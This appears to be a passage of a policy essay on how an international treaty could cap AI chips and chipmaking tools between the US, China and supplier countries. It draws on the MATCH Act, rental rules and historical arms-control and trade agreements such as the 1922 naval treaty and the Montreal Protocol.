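The starting estimate matters most under a freeze, where it changes the result sixfold. It also determines whether a 5-to-1 ratio lets China add 5 million H100-equivalents or none. Equal additions and convergence depend less on it, so they are easier to agree on while the two governments distrust each other's numbers.

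A freeze would also force China to decide whether to declare its smuggled chips. Declaring them would give it a larger allowance but would mean admitting that its companies had evaded American law. If it hid them, it would begin the treaty with a secret stock. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date might be worth the political objections it would raise, since inspectors need an honest count more than they need to punish old smuggling.

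These figures ignore retired chips, which can greatly change the result. Suppose that all the chips now in use wear out within five years, and that replacements count towards the yearly 2 million. Each country would then have 10 million chips, so the United States would have lost two-thirds of its compute and all of its lead. If replacements don't count, the United States would lead by 40 million to 11 million. If American negotiators agree to equal additions without settling whether replacements count, the United States could therefore end up with 30 million fewer chips than they expected.

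China would also need a way to get the chips it was allowed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Suppose the treaty let each country add 2 million H100-equivalents a year, but Chinese factories could make only 500,000 a year and no other country would sell to China. After five years, the United States would have 40 million and China 3.5 million. China would therefore want the treaty to include a right to buy chips, or the tools to make them.

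### Chips that a country rents

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. If an American company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company, a treaty could count the chip towards Malaysia's, America's or China's allowance, depending on whether it assigns chips by location, owner or user.

Counting the rented million as China's halves the ratio under a freeze, from 30:1 to 15:1. Under equal additions it makes little difference at first, giving 40:12 after five years instead of 40:11. But if the treaty counts chips only by location, China can use up its own allowance and then rent other countries' chips. If Malaysia could add 500,000 chips a year and rented them all to Chinese companies, those companies could use 14.5 million after five years, including the million they rent now.

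These amounts are substantial compared with what China has. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The American rule of November 2026 counts chips by who uses them. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if the centre gives companies with Chinese parent firms access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule blocks will set back the country's supply for training advanced models by a little over a month by the end of 2028. But the rule does not yet cover data centres in the United States, and it exempts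 computing used only to recommend content, which officials may find hard to distinguish from other work. A treaty that counted chips by user would need inspectors to check data centres' customers as well as their chips.

A rented chip is also worth less to China than one it owns, because the government of the company renting it out can cut off access. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, an American think tank, told ChinaTalk that the United States has enormous leverage over rented chips, loses that leverage over chips once they are exported, and has very little over chips that China makes itself. Beijing could reasonably ask for each rented chip to count as less than a full chip. But under a freeze it would want them to count in full, because they would raise its allowance.

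### Why a limit on tools preserves a lead for longer

A country that buys 2 million chips a year has 10 million after five years and 20 million after ten, ignoring any that wear out. Buying chipmaking machines is different because each one keeps making chips. Suppose a country buys 90 lithography machines a year, and each supports the production of 10,000 H100-equivalents annually (an invented figure). The country makes 900,000 H100-equivalents in the first year and 4.5 million in the fifth. Its total is 13.5 million after five years and almost 50 million after ten. If machine sales stopped after five years, its factories could still make 4.5 million a year.

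Brown estimates that China imported 90 immersion DUV machines a year in 2024 and 2025. The most advanced one that China can still buy can make the processors and some of the memory in Huawei's AI chips.

Brown's think tank calculated how many AI chips China could make if lithography were the only constraint, assuming that Chinese firms learned to make the etching and deposition tools they now buy abroad. With the lithography machines it already has, China could make about a tenth as much AI compute as the United States through 2035, even if it made no phone chips. If it kept importing the machines at the recent rate, it might nearly match the United States within ten years. That would also require American production to level off and Beijing to give AI chips priority, so Brown presented it as one possibility among several.

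The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) takes a more alarmed tone, predicting that China's several hundred DUV machines will be able to print millions of high-end chips. The two findings are compatible, since several million chips a year could still be a tenth of American output. Both groups want tighter controls on the machines, which the MATCH Act would impose.

The calculation also depends on how soon China can make its own immersion machines. Brown doesn't expect it to make enough good ones until some way into the 2030s. *Inclusive governance takes center stage*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that Chinese industry planned five immersion machines for 2026 and around 20 for 2027. It calls them a defensive step for ordinary chips. Even so, if they work as well as ASML's, which the editorial doesn't claim, 20 machines a year would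 equal more than a fifth of what China has been importing.

If a treaty gave the United States and China the same chip allowance but left China without chipmaking machines, the two would look equal only while the treaty lasted. On the day it ended, American companies could order from TSMC at full capacity, while China could make perhaps a tenth as much. China would therefore have more to fear from the treaty's collapse, and its threats to leave would carry less weight. American negotiators might see that as a safeguard, but Chinese negotiators would probably ask for machines, or for limits on factory capacity in all supplier countries.

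### The purpose of an American lead

Some American advocates see a lasting lead as the purpose of restricting chips. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) wants to keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less powerful compute to other partners. She argues that the country that provides the world's compute will influence the rules for its use, and she would prefer it to be a democracy.

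Brown argues for cutting off DUV machines partly because a lead lasting into the 2030s would give the United States more time to deal with the risks of increasingly powerful AI. The argument has some force, because a developer that is years ahead can stop to test a dangerous model without being overtaken, while one that is only weeks ahead may not dare to. But a lead allows caution without ensuring it. American companies also race each other, and a freeze at 30 to 1 would not slow that race unless it came with limits on training. The lead in AI may also be shorter than the lead in chips, since Chinese developers can copy published methods or train on the outputs of American models.

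Others who want to restrict chips for safety oppose a bid for American dominance. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider a US government project to race ahead and take unilateral control of AI development. They think this would carry high risks of war and of losing control of the AI, and they prefer an internationally agreed halt.

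Critics of a freeze say that China would never sign one. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. A freeze would require it to accept a disadvantage that it blames on American coercion. Supporters can reply that China may do even worse without a treaty. According to Epoch AI figures relayed in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60 to 63% of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026. If that trend continued, a ratio of 30 to 1 might later seem favorable to China. Japan's government accepted an unequal limit for much the same reason a century ago.

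### The naval ratios of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably afford. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop and divide the permitted tonnage roughly in proportion to existing naval strength. The resulting treaty, signed in February 1922, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each.

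Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, and the delegations argued over how to count unfinished ships. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Japan would give way if he held firm. Japan accepted 60%. In return, it kept the new battleship Mutsu, and the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, thought that Japan could not win an unrestricted building race against American industry and would probably end up with less than 60% without a limit.

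Many Japanese officers never accepted that reasoning. The treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, so the navies competed in building cruisers until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited them too. That treaty raised Japan's share in some types of ship, but it caused a political crisis in Tokyo, where opponents accused the government of overruling the navy. By 1934 Japan was demanding the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. That December it gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

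Japan had reasons to leave besides the unequal ratio. Its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and it had withdrawn from the League of Nations in 1933, so it might have abandoned naval limits even on equal terms. But resentment of the ratio gave the treaty's opponents an argument for over a decade. The treaty still restrained battleship building for fourteen years, which may be long enough for a chip treaty meant to gain time for safety research.

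The Washington treaty allowed Japan 60% of the American battleship tonnage, a share Japan eventually rejected. A freeze at 30 to 1 would give China about 3% of the American chip total, while a 60% share would entitle it to 18 million H100-equivalents. A chip treaty would also have to deal with replacements much more often. The Washington treaty normally allowed a battleship to be replaced only after twenty years, and a data centre might change its chips four times in that period.

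### Countries with few chips

Epoch AI estimates that only about 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. A freeze would be worst for countries with no AI chips, because their allowance would be zero. Equal additions for every country are impossible, since 2 million chips a year for each of some 190 countries would come to 380 million a year, about nine times the world's current stock.

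An allowance per person would favour populous countries instead. Under a cap of 7 million chips a year, India would be entitled to about 1.2 million and the United States to about 300,000. American companies would hardly accept that unless they could buy some of India's permits. A more modest rule might guarantee every country a minimum and divide the rest by one of the four rules above.

The United States tried a version of this in the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the rule put countries into three groups. A small group of close allies could buy chips almost without restriction, while arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, could not buy any. Each country in the large middle group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents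 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States.

Companies could exceed the national caps if they met strict security standards, but the rule limited where they could build. A large cloud company with trusted status could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and no more than 25% of its AI chips in the whole group. American companies had to keep most of theirs in the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per company each year needed no licence, but the Carnegie Endowment warned that a buyer could set up several shell companies to buy more.

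India, Israel and other partners complained about being left out of the favoured group. The rule did not specify how a country could move up, which added to a perception that Washington meant to exclude poorer countries permanently. The Carnegie Endowment recommended keeping the groups but admitting more allies to the favoured one, raising India's cap and letting countries negotiate promotion. Egan reports that even close allies have called for compute that doesn't depend on the United States. Without a reliable way to buy American chips, such countries would have more reason to help China become an alternative supplier.

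The national caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. That month, according to Egan, the Trump administration made a deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The rule would have capped the country at 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years, unless it signed an agreement or the chips went to approved companies.

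The department formally repealed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that restricted renting. The replacement sets no numerical caps for countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the new rule added Malaysia and four others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the Emirates also need licences, except for deals among companies that Washington has already approved.

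Under the old rule, a Malaysian minister planning a data centre could have looked up the country's limit. Now the limit depends on case-by-case decisions by American officials. Those decisions may be more generous, but they give a country little to plan around and no rule to appeal to. A treaty that published each country's allowance and the conditions for raising it would at least avoid that problem, even if the first allowance were small.

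### Priority for domestic buyers

The GAIN AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would have given American customers priority over foreign ones. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* explains that a chipmaker seeking an export licence would have to certify that no American buyer was waiting for the same chips and that the export would not disrupt domestic supply. Otherwise the Commerce Department would normally refuse the licence. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final text that December.

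A similar test now applies to sales to China. An exporter seeking a licence for the H200 has to show that the sale won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

Under a production cap, domestic priority would leave other countries with only the chips that American buyers did not order. Suppose the cap lets makers sell 7 million chips, and at the price they charge, American buyers order 5 million and foreign buyers 4 million. Sharing the shortage in proportion to orders gives the Americans 3.9 million and the others 3.1 million. With domestic priority, the Americans get all 5 million and the others get 2 million, half of what they ordered. Priority matters only while orders exceed the cap. If makers raised the price until orders fell to 7 million, they could fill every order.

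American Action Forum, a Washington think tank that favours narrow controls, argues that the bill would not have helped the startups and universities it was meant for, because their main difficulty is affording the chips and priority in buying them does not lower the price. The think tank also cites estimates that if American companies withdrew from foreign markets, South Korean firms could gain $21 billion in sales, European firms $15 billion and Taiwanese firms $14 billion. Those gains would be much smaller under a treaty that capped every chipmaker, since foreign firms would not be free to expand.

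Other supplier countries could also claim priority. If Taiwan put its own buyers first for TSMC's chips, and South Korea did the same for its high-bandwidth memory, American companies would have to wait for what was left.

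## Holding supplier countries to the same rules

American toolmakers have complained since 2022 that the US government restricts them more tightly than the Dutch and Japanese governments restrict their competitors. In 2026 Congress took up a bill that would press the allies to adopt the American rules and, if they refused, apply those rules to their companies.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April. It would ban sales of chipmaking tools to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea when those countries can't yet supply the tools themselves. A tool would be exempt if their own producers could meet 75% of their demand with machines that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be equally willing to use. The ban expressly covers every DUV immersion machine and the tools that make the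 vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory. Foreign companies could still equip the factories they already own in China, which matters most to Samsung and SK Hynix.

Another part of the bill bars exports of almost anything containing American technology to factories run by Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and to China's toolmakers.

Under the Senate version, allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. American officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking concrete steps to comply. If an ally still refused, the Commerce Department would claim jurisdiction over its machines, either by extending the foreign direct product rule or by restricting the American parts inside them. Any American content would be enough. ASML could hardly avoid that, since its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for its machines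 in San Diego. The United States would lift its controls on an ally that adopted equivalent ones, and reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives the allies more time but leaves American officials less choice. The Senate version requires the fallback only once officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would damage national security. The House version requires the fallback unless officials certify that every ally has complied. It also forbids officials to use the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies, an unusually open statement of commercial purpose in a security bill.

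| | U.S. Senate bill | U.S. House of Representatives substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Longest possible wait | 240 days | 300 days |
| Servicing at restricted factories | licence needed, with a policy of refusing it | licence needed |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

The House wording on servicing is ambiguous. It requires officials to review servicing licences under "the same standard", which could mean the presumption of refusal that applies to exports, or only that Americans and allies face the same test. Whether an engineer is allowed to visit could depend on which reading the Commerce Department chose.

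The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), and its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Eastland's Bloomberg report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, says his was the last approval the sponsors needed. It also cites unnamed people who said negotiators had softened the servicing ban into a licence requirement, but Congress had not yet published the text. Both chambers still had to pass the defence act, as they have every year for half a century.

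### Fairness to toolmakers, and to ASML

The sponsors present the bill partly as a matter of fairness. A statement by Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, promises that controls will apply uniformly to American and allied firms. The fairness argument is strongest for servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese factories that American companies need a licence to serve. The argument is also strong for etching and deposition tools, where Tokyo Electron has American competitors.

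For lithography the argument is much weaker, because no American company makes a rival machine. Yet after an amendment removed one type of etching tool, lithography machines were the only tools that the House bill banned from the whole of China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The United States and the Netherlands would have the same rule, but the Dutch would bear most of the new cost. The reason for including these machines therefore has to be security. The Republican congressman John Moolenaar appealed to both the shared security interest and the Dutch commercial one, telling a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

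The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that he aimed to stop the bill from passing, according to Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on each other, and that Europe's controls had no leaks, according to Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*. He may well be right about leaks. The sales that anger Congress are mostly legal under Dutch law, so the two sides disagree more about what to restrict than about how well Europe enforces its rules.

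France and Ireland supported the Dutch at a meeting of European trade ministers, while Poland's representative urged both sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*. Germany also has a stake because Zeiss, a German company, makes the optics for ASML's machines. Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, criticized the bill, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

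ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Commentators usually put ASML's servicing revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, but IO+ reported that as much as $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. China has also adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML might have to choose which country's law to break.

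It is also uncertain whether ending the servicing would do much. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines would stop working within a year, but it points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China. Those engineers could keep repairing the same machines for a Chinese employer. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites a pseudonymous lithography expert who expects the machines to pass to a Chinese toolmaker, which could take them apart and study them. Spare parts, especially lasers, would probably be harder to replace than the engineers.

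### Chips for China, but no machines

The Dutch also see an American company selling China the kind of chips the machines would let it make. The Commerce Department approved sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick*. Few of those chips reached China, but the approvals weaken the claim that everyone has to make sacrifices for security.

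Rules can reasonably be stricter for machines than for chips, because the machines last longer than the chips they make. But Americans sell most of the chips and the Dutch sell most of the lithography machines, so stricter rules for machines also shift more of the losses to the Dutch. The defence package would narrow the gap without closing it. By Eastland's description, another of its bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as good as Blackwell for at least 18 months but leave the older H200 on the market. President Trump already refuses to sell the chips it would block.

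A treaty could answer the complaint by restricting chips, memory and chipmaking machines from the same date and having one body judge requests for exceptions. Each supplier country would then give up some sales, and when its companies complained, it could point to what the other countries had given up.

### Forcing allies to comply

European governments successfully resisted similar pressure in 1982. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. That June he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies using American technology under licence. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and France ordered one American-owned firm to ship its compressors. The Europeans were especially irritated that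 Reagan was trying to block their manufacturers' sales to the Soviet Union after lifting an embargo on American grain sales there the year before. He withdrew the pipeline sanctions in November.

The United States has a stronger position over chipmaking tools. It supplies parts that ASML would take years to replace, and it has already used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from serving Huawei. But using that power gives foreign firms a reason to design products without American parts. In 1999 the United States began to regulate exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons. In response, a French-Italian manufacturer advertised a satellite that it said contained no restricted American parts, and sold it to China.

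Coercion is an especially poor way to build a treaty, because an ally that joins under threat has a strong reason to leave or enforce the rules half-heartedly once the threat fades. But coercion can be quick. The MATCH Act would impose common rules within about ten months, while governments took years to negotiate the agreements described below.

### Clubs of suppliers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris from 1950 to 1994. No treaty established it. Its members, eventually 17, agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each enforced the lists under its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception, which any other member could veto.

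The veto protected every member from being undercut, but it also made members suspicious of one another. To get an exception, a government had to reveal the details of a planned sale to governments whose own companies might want the customer. Europeans suspected that Washington delayed their sales for commercial reasons, and the United States' own frequent applications for exceptions added to the suspicion. Around 1970, for example, Washington held up a British sale of ICL computers to a Soviet physics institute until Britain accepted conditions on their use. The Americans said they were worried about nuclear research, and they may have been, but IBM was ICL's main competitor, so British officials had reason to wonder whether the motive was commercial.

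CoCom had no inspectors, and although the United States, Norway and Japan had the same rule, this did not ensure that all three checked what was being shipped. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold a Soviet shipyard computer-controlled machines for milling submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The export papers described a simpler model, and Japan's trade ministry approved the sale. When the sale became public in 1987, the US Congress was furious, and it imposed sanctions on both companies the next year.

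The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, CoCom's successor, dropped the veto over individual sales. Russia is a member and can block additions to its control lists, which is one reason the United States and its allies have adopted their newer chip controls outside it.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group take the spread of nuclear weapons more seriously than most commercial disputes. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London the next year, partly because they feared that competition for orders would lead them to weaken their conditions of sale. West Germany had just agreed to sell Brazil an entire nuclear fuel industry, including enrichment, and France was negotiating to sell plants for extracting plutonium. The group published common conditions of sale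 in 1978.

Those conditions are still not legally binding, and the group decides by consensus. But it has a useful rule against undercutting. When one member refuses to export certain dual-use goods, it notifies the others, and they are supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. For chip tools, such a rule would stop a chipmaker that had been refused an American etching machine from quietly ordering a Japanese one.

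The group's large members have bent its rules. In 2008 the United States persuaded it to exempt India from the rule that buyers must open all their nuclear sites to inspection, which allowed American, French and Russian companies to compete for Indian orders. China later supplied Pakistan with more reactors, claiming that a promise made before it joined the group in 2004 covered them. A group that decides by consensus can keep suppliers roughly in line for decades, but it can do little when a powerful member wants an exception.

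### The Montreal Protocol's entry threshold

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its drafters had to persuade governments to restrict their chemical companies without knowing whether other governments would do the same. Article 16 therefore delayed the treaty until enough of them had joined. It would enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Otherwise, it would enter into force 90 days after these conditions were met. Enough governments ratified the treaty for it to start on the planned date.

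The threshold is measured by consumption, which the protocol defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that ratified early could be sure its companies would not be bound while most of the market was free. However, any group of countries with more than a third of consumption could have kept the treaty from taking effect.

If an AI chip treaty copied the two-thirds rule, it could enter into force with several of the main supplier countries still outside it, because one country could meet the threshold alone whichever measure the drafters chose. The United States could do so if the treaty assigned chips to their designer's home country, Taiwan if it counted where factories make the most advanced processors, South Korea if it counted high-bandwidth memory, and the Netherlands if it counted EUV machines.

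Separate thresholds for each step in the supply chain would work better. The treaty could require the participation of countries with 90% of the market in each of four steps: chip design, advanced fabrication, high-bandwidth memory and lithography. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would then all have to join, though Taiwan would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. Each of the four could also delay the treaty and demand concessions for joining.

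China's share of each step is too small for any of these thresholds to require its ratification, but few governments would want a treaty without China, so drafters would have to name it as a required party. Naming many countries this way is risky. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 listed states, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A chip treaty could name only two or three states and use market shares for the others.

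### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties

A threshold protects governments that ratify early, but it doesn't give the rest a reason to follow. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol gives them one by restricting trade with countries that stay out. Under the 1987 text, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Within three years, they had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and they had to ban imports of those products from non-parties a year after the list took effect. They also had to study whether they could restrict goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, which might have included electronics.

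The original text was less strict about exports. From 1993, developing countries could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Developed countries could, but they could no longer subtract those exports from their official consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 to another party counted as consuming 80. If it exported the 20 to a non-party, it counted as consuming all 100, and had to cut use at home to stay within its limit. A 1990 amendment replaced these rules with a ban on all exports of the chemicals to non-parties. Parties also agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and not to subsidise sales of plants and equipment for making them.

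Article 4 also let members trade as usual with a country that had not joined, if a meeting of the parties found that the country was complying with the limits and had reported the necessary data. A similar clause would suit a chip producer that could not formally sign a treaty.

The ban threatened to cut non-parties off from most of their export market, and the threat grew with each country that joined. The economist Scott Barrett credits the ban with much of the treaty's success. South Korea, which exported many products that might have ended up on the list, joined in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Countries also joined because substitutes for the chemicals became cheaper and poorer countries received money to switch to them.

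A chip treaty could borrow both of the protocol's export rules. In the first years, chips sold to a non-party could count against the selling country's allowance. If the United States were allowed to add 2 million H100-equivalents a year and its companies sold 200,000 to a non-party, it could install only 1.8 million at home. American cloud companies would then have their own reason to object to the sale. Once most suppliers had joined, the treaty could ban exports of chips, memory and tools to non-parties.

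Banning imports would do less than it did for ozone. A country's chipmakers might sell mostly at home, as Huawei does, so the country would care much less about losing foreign buyers than about losing foreign machines and memory. A chip treaty would also have to cover computing services, because a non-party could install its chips at home and rent them to companies in member countries over the internet. Under the protocol's approach, members would ban those rentals much as they banned refrigerators containing the chemicals.

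The MATCH Act only partly resembles the protocol. Both threaten to restrict trade with China, but governments negotiated the protocol's restrictions together and applied them to every non-party. Any non-party could end the restrictions it faced by joining, while China can get off the MATCH Act's list only by making the machines itself.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Supplier countries already have something like a club in Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration early, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the first months of 2026. The Netherlands attended the founding summit but did not sign there, and Taiwan took part as a guest.

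Members say they will coordinate investment, reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers and keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. These are political promises without legal force. The declaration doesn't commit members to a cap on chips, a common list of export controls or a ban on trade with outsiders. It provides no inspectors and no penalty for a member that sells to China. It also doesn't protect members from one another's laws. Japan signed it, but the MATCH Act would still give the United States jurisdiction over Tokyo Electron's machines.

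Supplier countries could use Pax Silica to agree on a common position before negotiating with China. It would be a poor foundation for the treaty itself, because its purpose is to strengthen its members' industries against China's. Beijing would probably see a chip limit that came out of it as part of that effort.

### Equal licensing and equal inspection

Two countries with identical rules can still treat their companies very differently. If Dutch officials approve most licences within a month and American officials take a year, customers will start ordering from Dutch suppliers such as ASML rather than American ones. The U.S. House of Representatives text counts lax licensing as a way for an ally to weaken its controls. A treaty could set common criteria and a deadline for licensing decisions, and require each government to report how many applications it approved. It could also forbid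 exemptions based on a company's nationality, such as the one for American cloud companies in the November rule on renting.

Inspections take up companies' time and can expose their secrets, so a company that has to admit inspectors will ask why its competitor does not have to. Governments faced this question while negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to open all their nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), while the five recognised nuclear powers would not. West Germany, Italy, Japan and other countries that were building up civil nuclear industries worried that inspections would interrupt work at their plants and let inspectors pass designs to American and British competitors.

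On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those of direct significance for national security. He said the United States was not asking others to accept safeguards that it would refuse itself. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The purpose was to put American and British companies under the same burden as companies in other countries. The treaty did not require either offer, and inspecting civil plants could not show that the two countries had no bombs, since both were known to have them.

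The offers helped, but West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan waited until 1976, after it had secured a promise of treatment as favourable as western Europe's. The British inspection agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980. The IAEA may choose from a long list of eligible American plants, but it has usually inspected only a few, because it prefers to spend its limited budget where it might discover a secret weapons programme. German and Japanese companies have therefore had many more inspections than American ones, despite the equality in principle.

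The burden of inspection would fall differently under an AI chip treaty, with factory inspectors working mostly in Taiwan and South Korea and data centre inspectors mostly in the United States. An American offer to open its commercial data centres first would place a real burden on American companies, and Taiwan or the Netherlands would find it hard to dismiss. Washington would surely want to exempt military sites, as Johnson did. That exemption would be more dangerous in a chip treaty, because a military data centre can train the same models as a commercial one. The treaty could at least require governments to count the chips they sent to exempt sites.

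### Protecting trade secrets during inspections

TSMC would be an obvious target for industrial spies working as inspectors. Knowing the temperatures, gases and timings used in its production steps, and the share of its chips that work, is worth billions of dollars to competitors. Inspectors could also learn from its records what Nvidia, AMD and Apple plan to sell. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked in similarly secretive industries for decades, under rules that a chip treaty could adapt.

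The IAEA's founding statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. Its standard agreement with states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also limits the agency to asking for the minimum information it needs. Under it, a government can insist that inspectors read especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of taking copies away, and it can reject an individual inspector. If one step in a plant involves commercial secrets, the government can ask the IAEA to draw a boundary around that step. Inspectors then measure the nuclear material that enters and leaves, without watching what happens inside.

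The boundary method would suit a chip factory well. Inspectors could count the blank wafers going in and the finished and scrapped ones coming out without seeing how TSMC etches them, though they would learn roughly how much the factory wastes. They would also need to tell AI chips from phone chips, perhaps by examining a sample of finished wafers, and to check from time to time that the boundary had no unrecorded exits.

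Makers of uranium centrifuges faced an even harder problem, because seeing their machines could help both a competitor and a bomb-maker. In the early 1980s Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia worked out a compromise with the IAEA and the European inspectorate. Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year at about two hours' notice. That gave operators enough time to cover sensitive equipment, but too little to rearrange the pipes and hide illegal enrichment. A data centre operator could also cover its cooling system in two hours, but would find it much harder to move thousands of chips.

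The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an annex on confidentiality. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a commission hears disputes about leaks. A member that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection. During one, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and may let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Inspectors can also set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they do not learn the recipe for a company's new drug or paint. A program that checked a data centre's work could similarly report only whether a training run exceeded the limit.

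Governments can also use secrecy as an excuse to weaken inspections. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country. Congress understandably feared losing commercial secrets, but inspectors who suspect cheating often need an independent laboratory to confirm it. If a chip treaty let each government add its own exceptions, the main supplier countries would end up with the weakest inspections, because they have the most valuable secrets to protect.

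### China's suspicion of tracked chips

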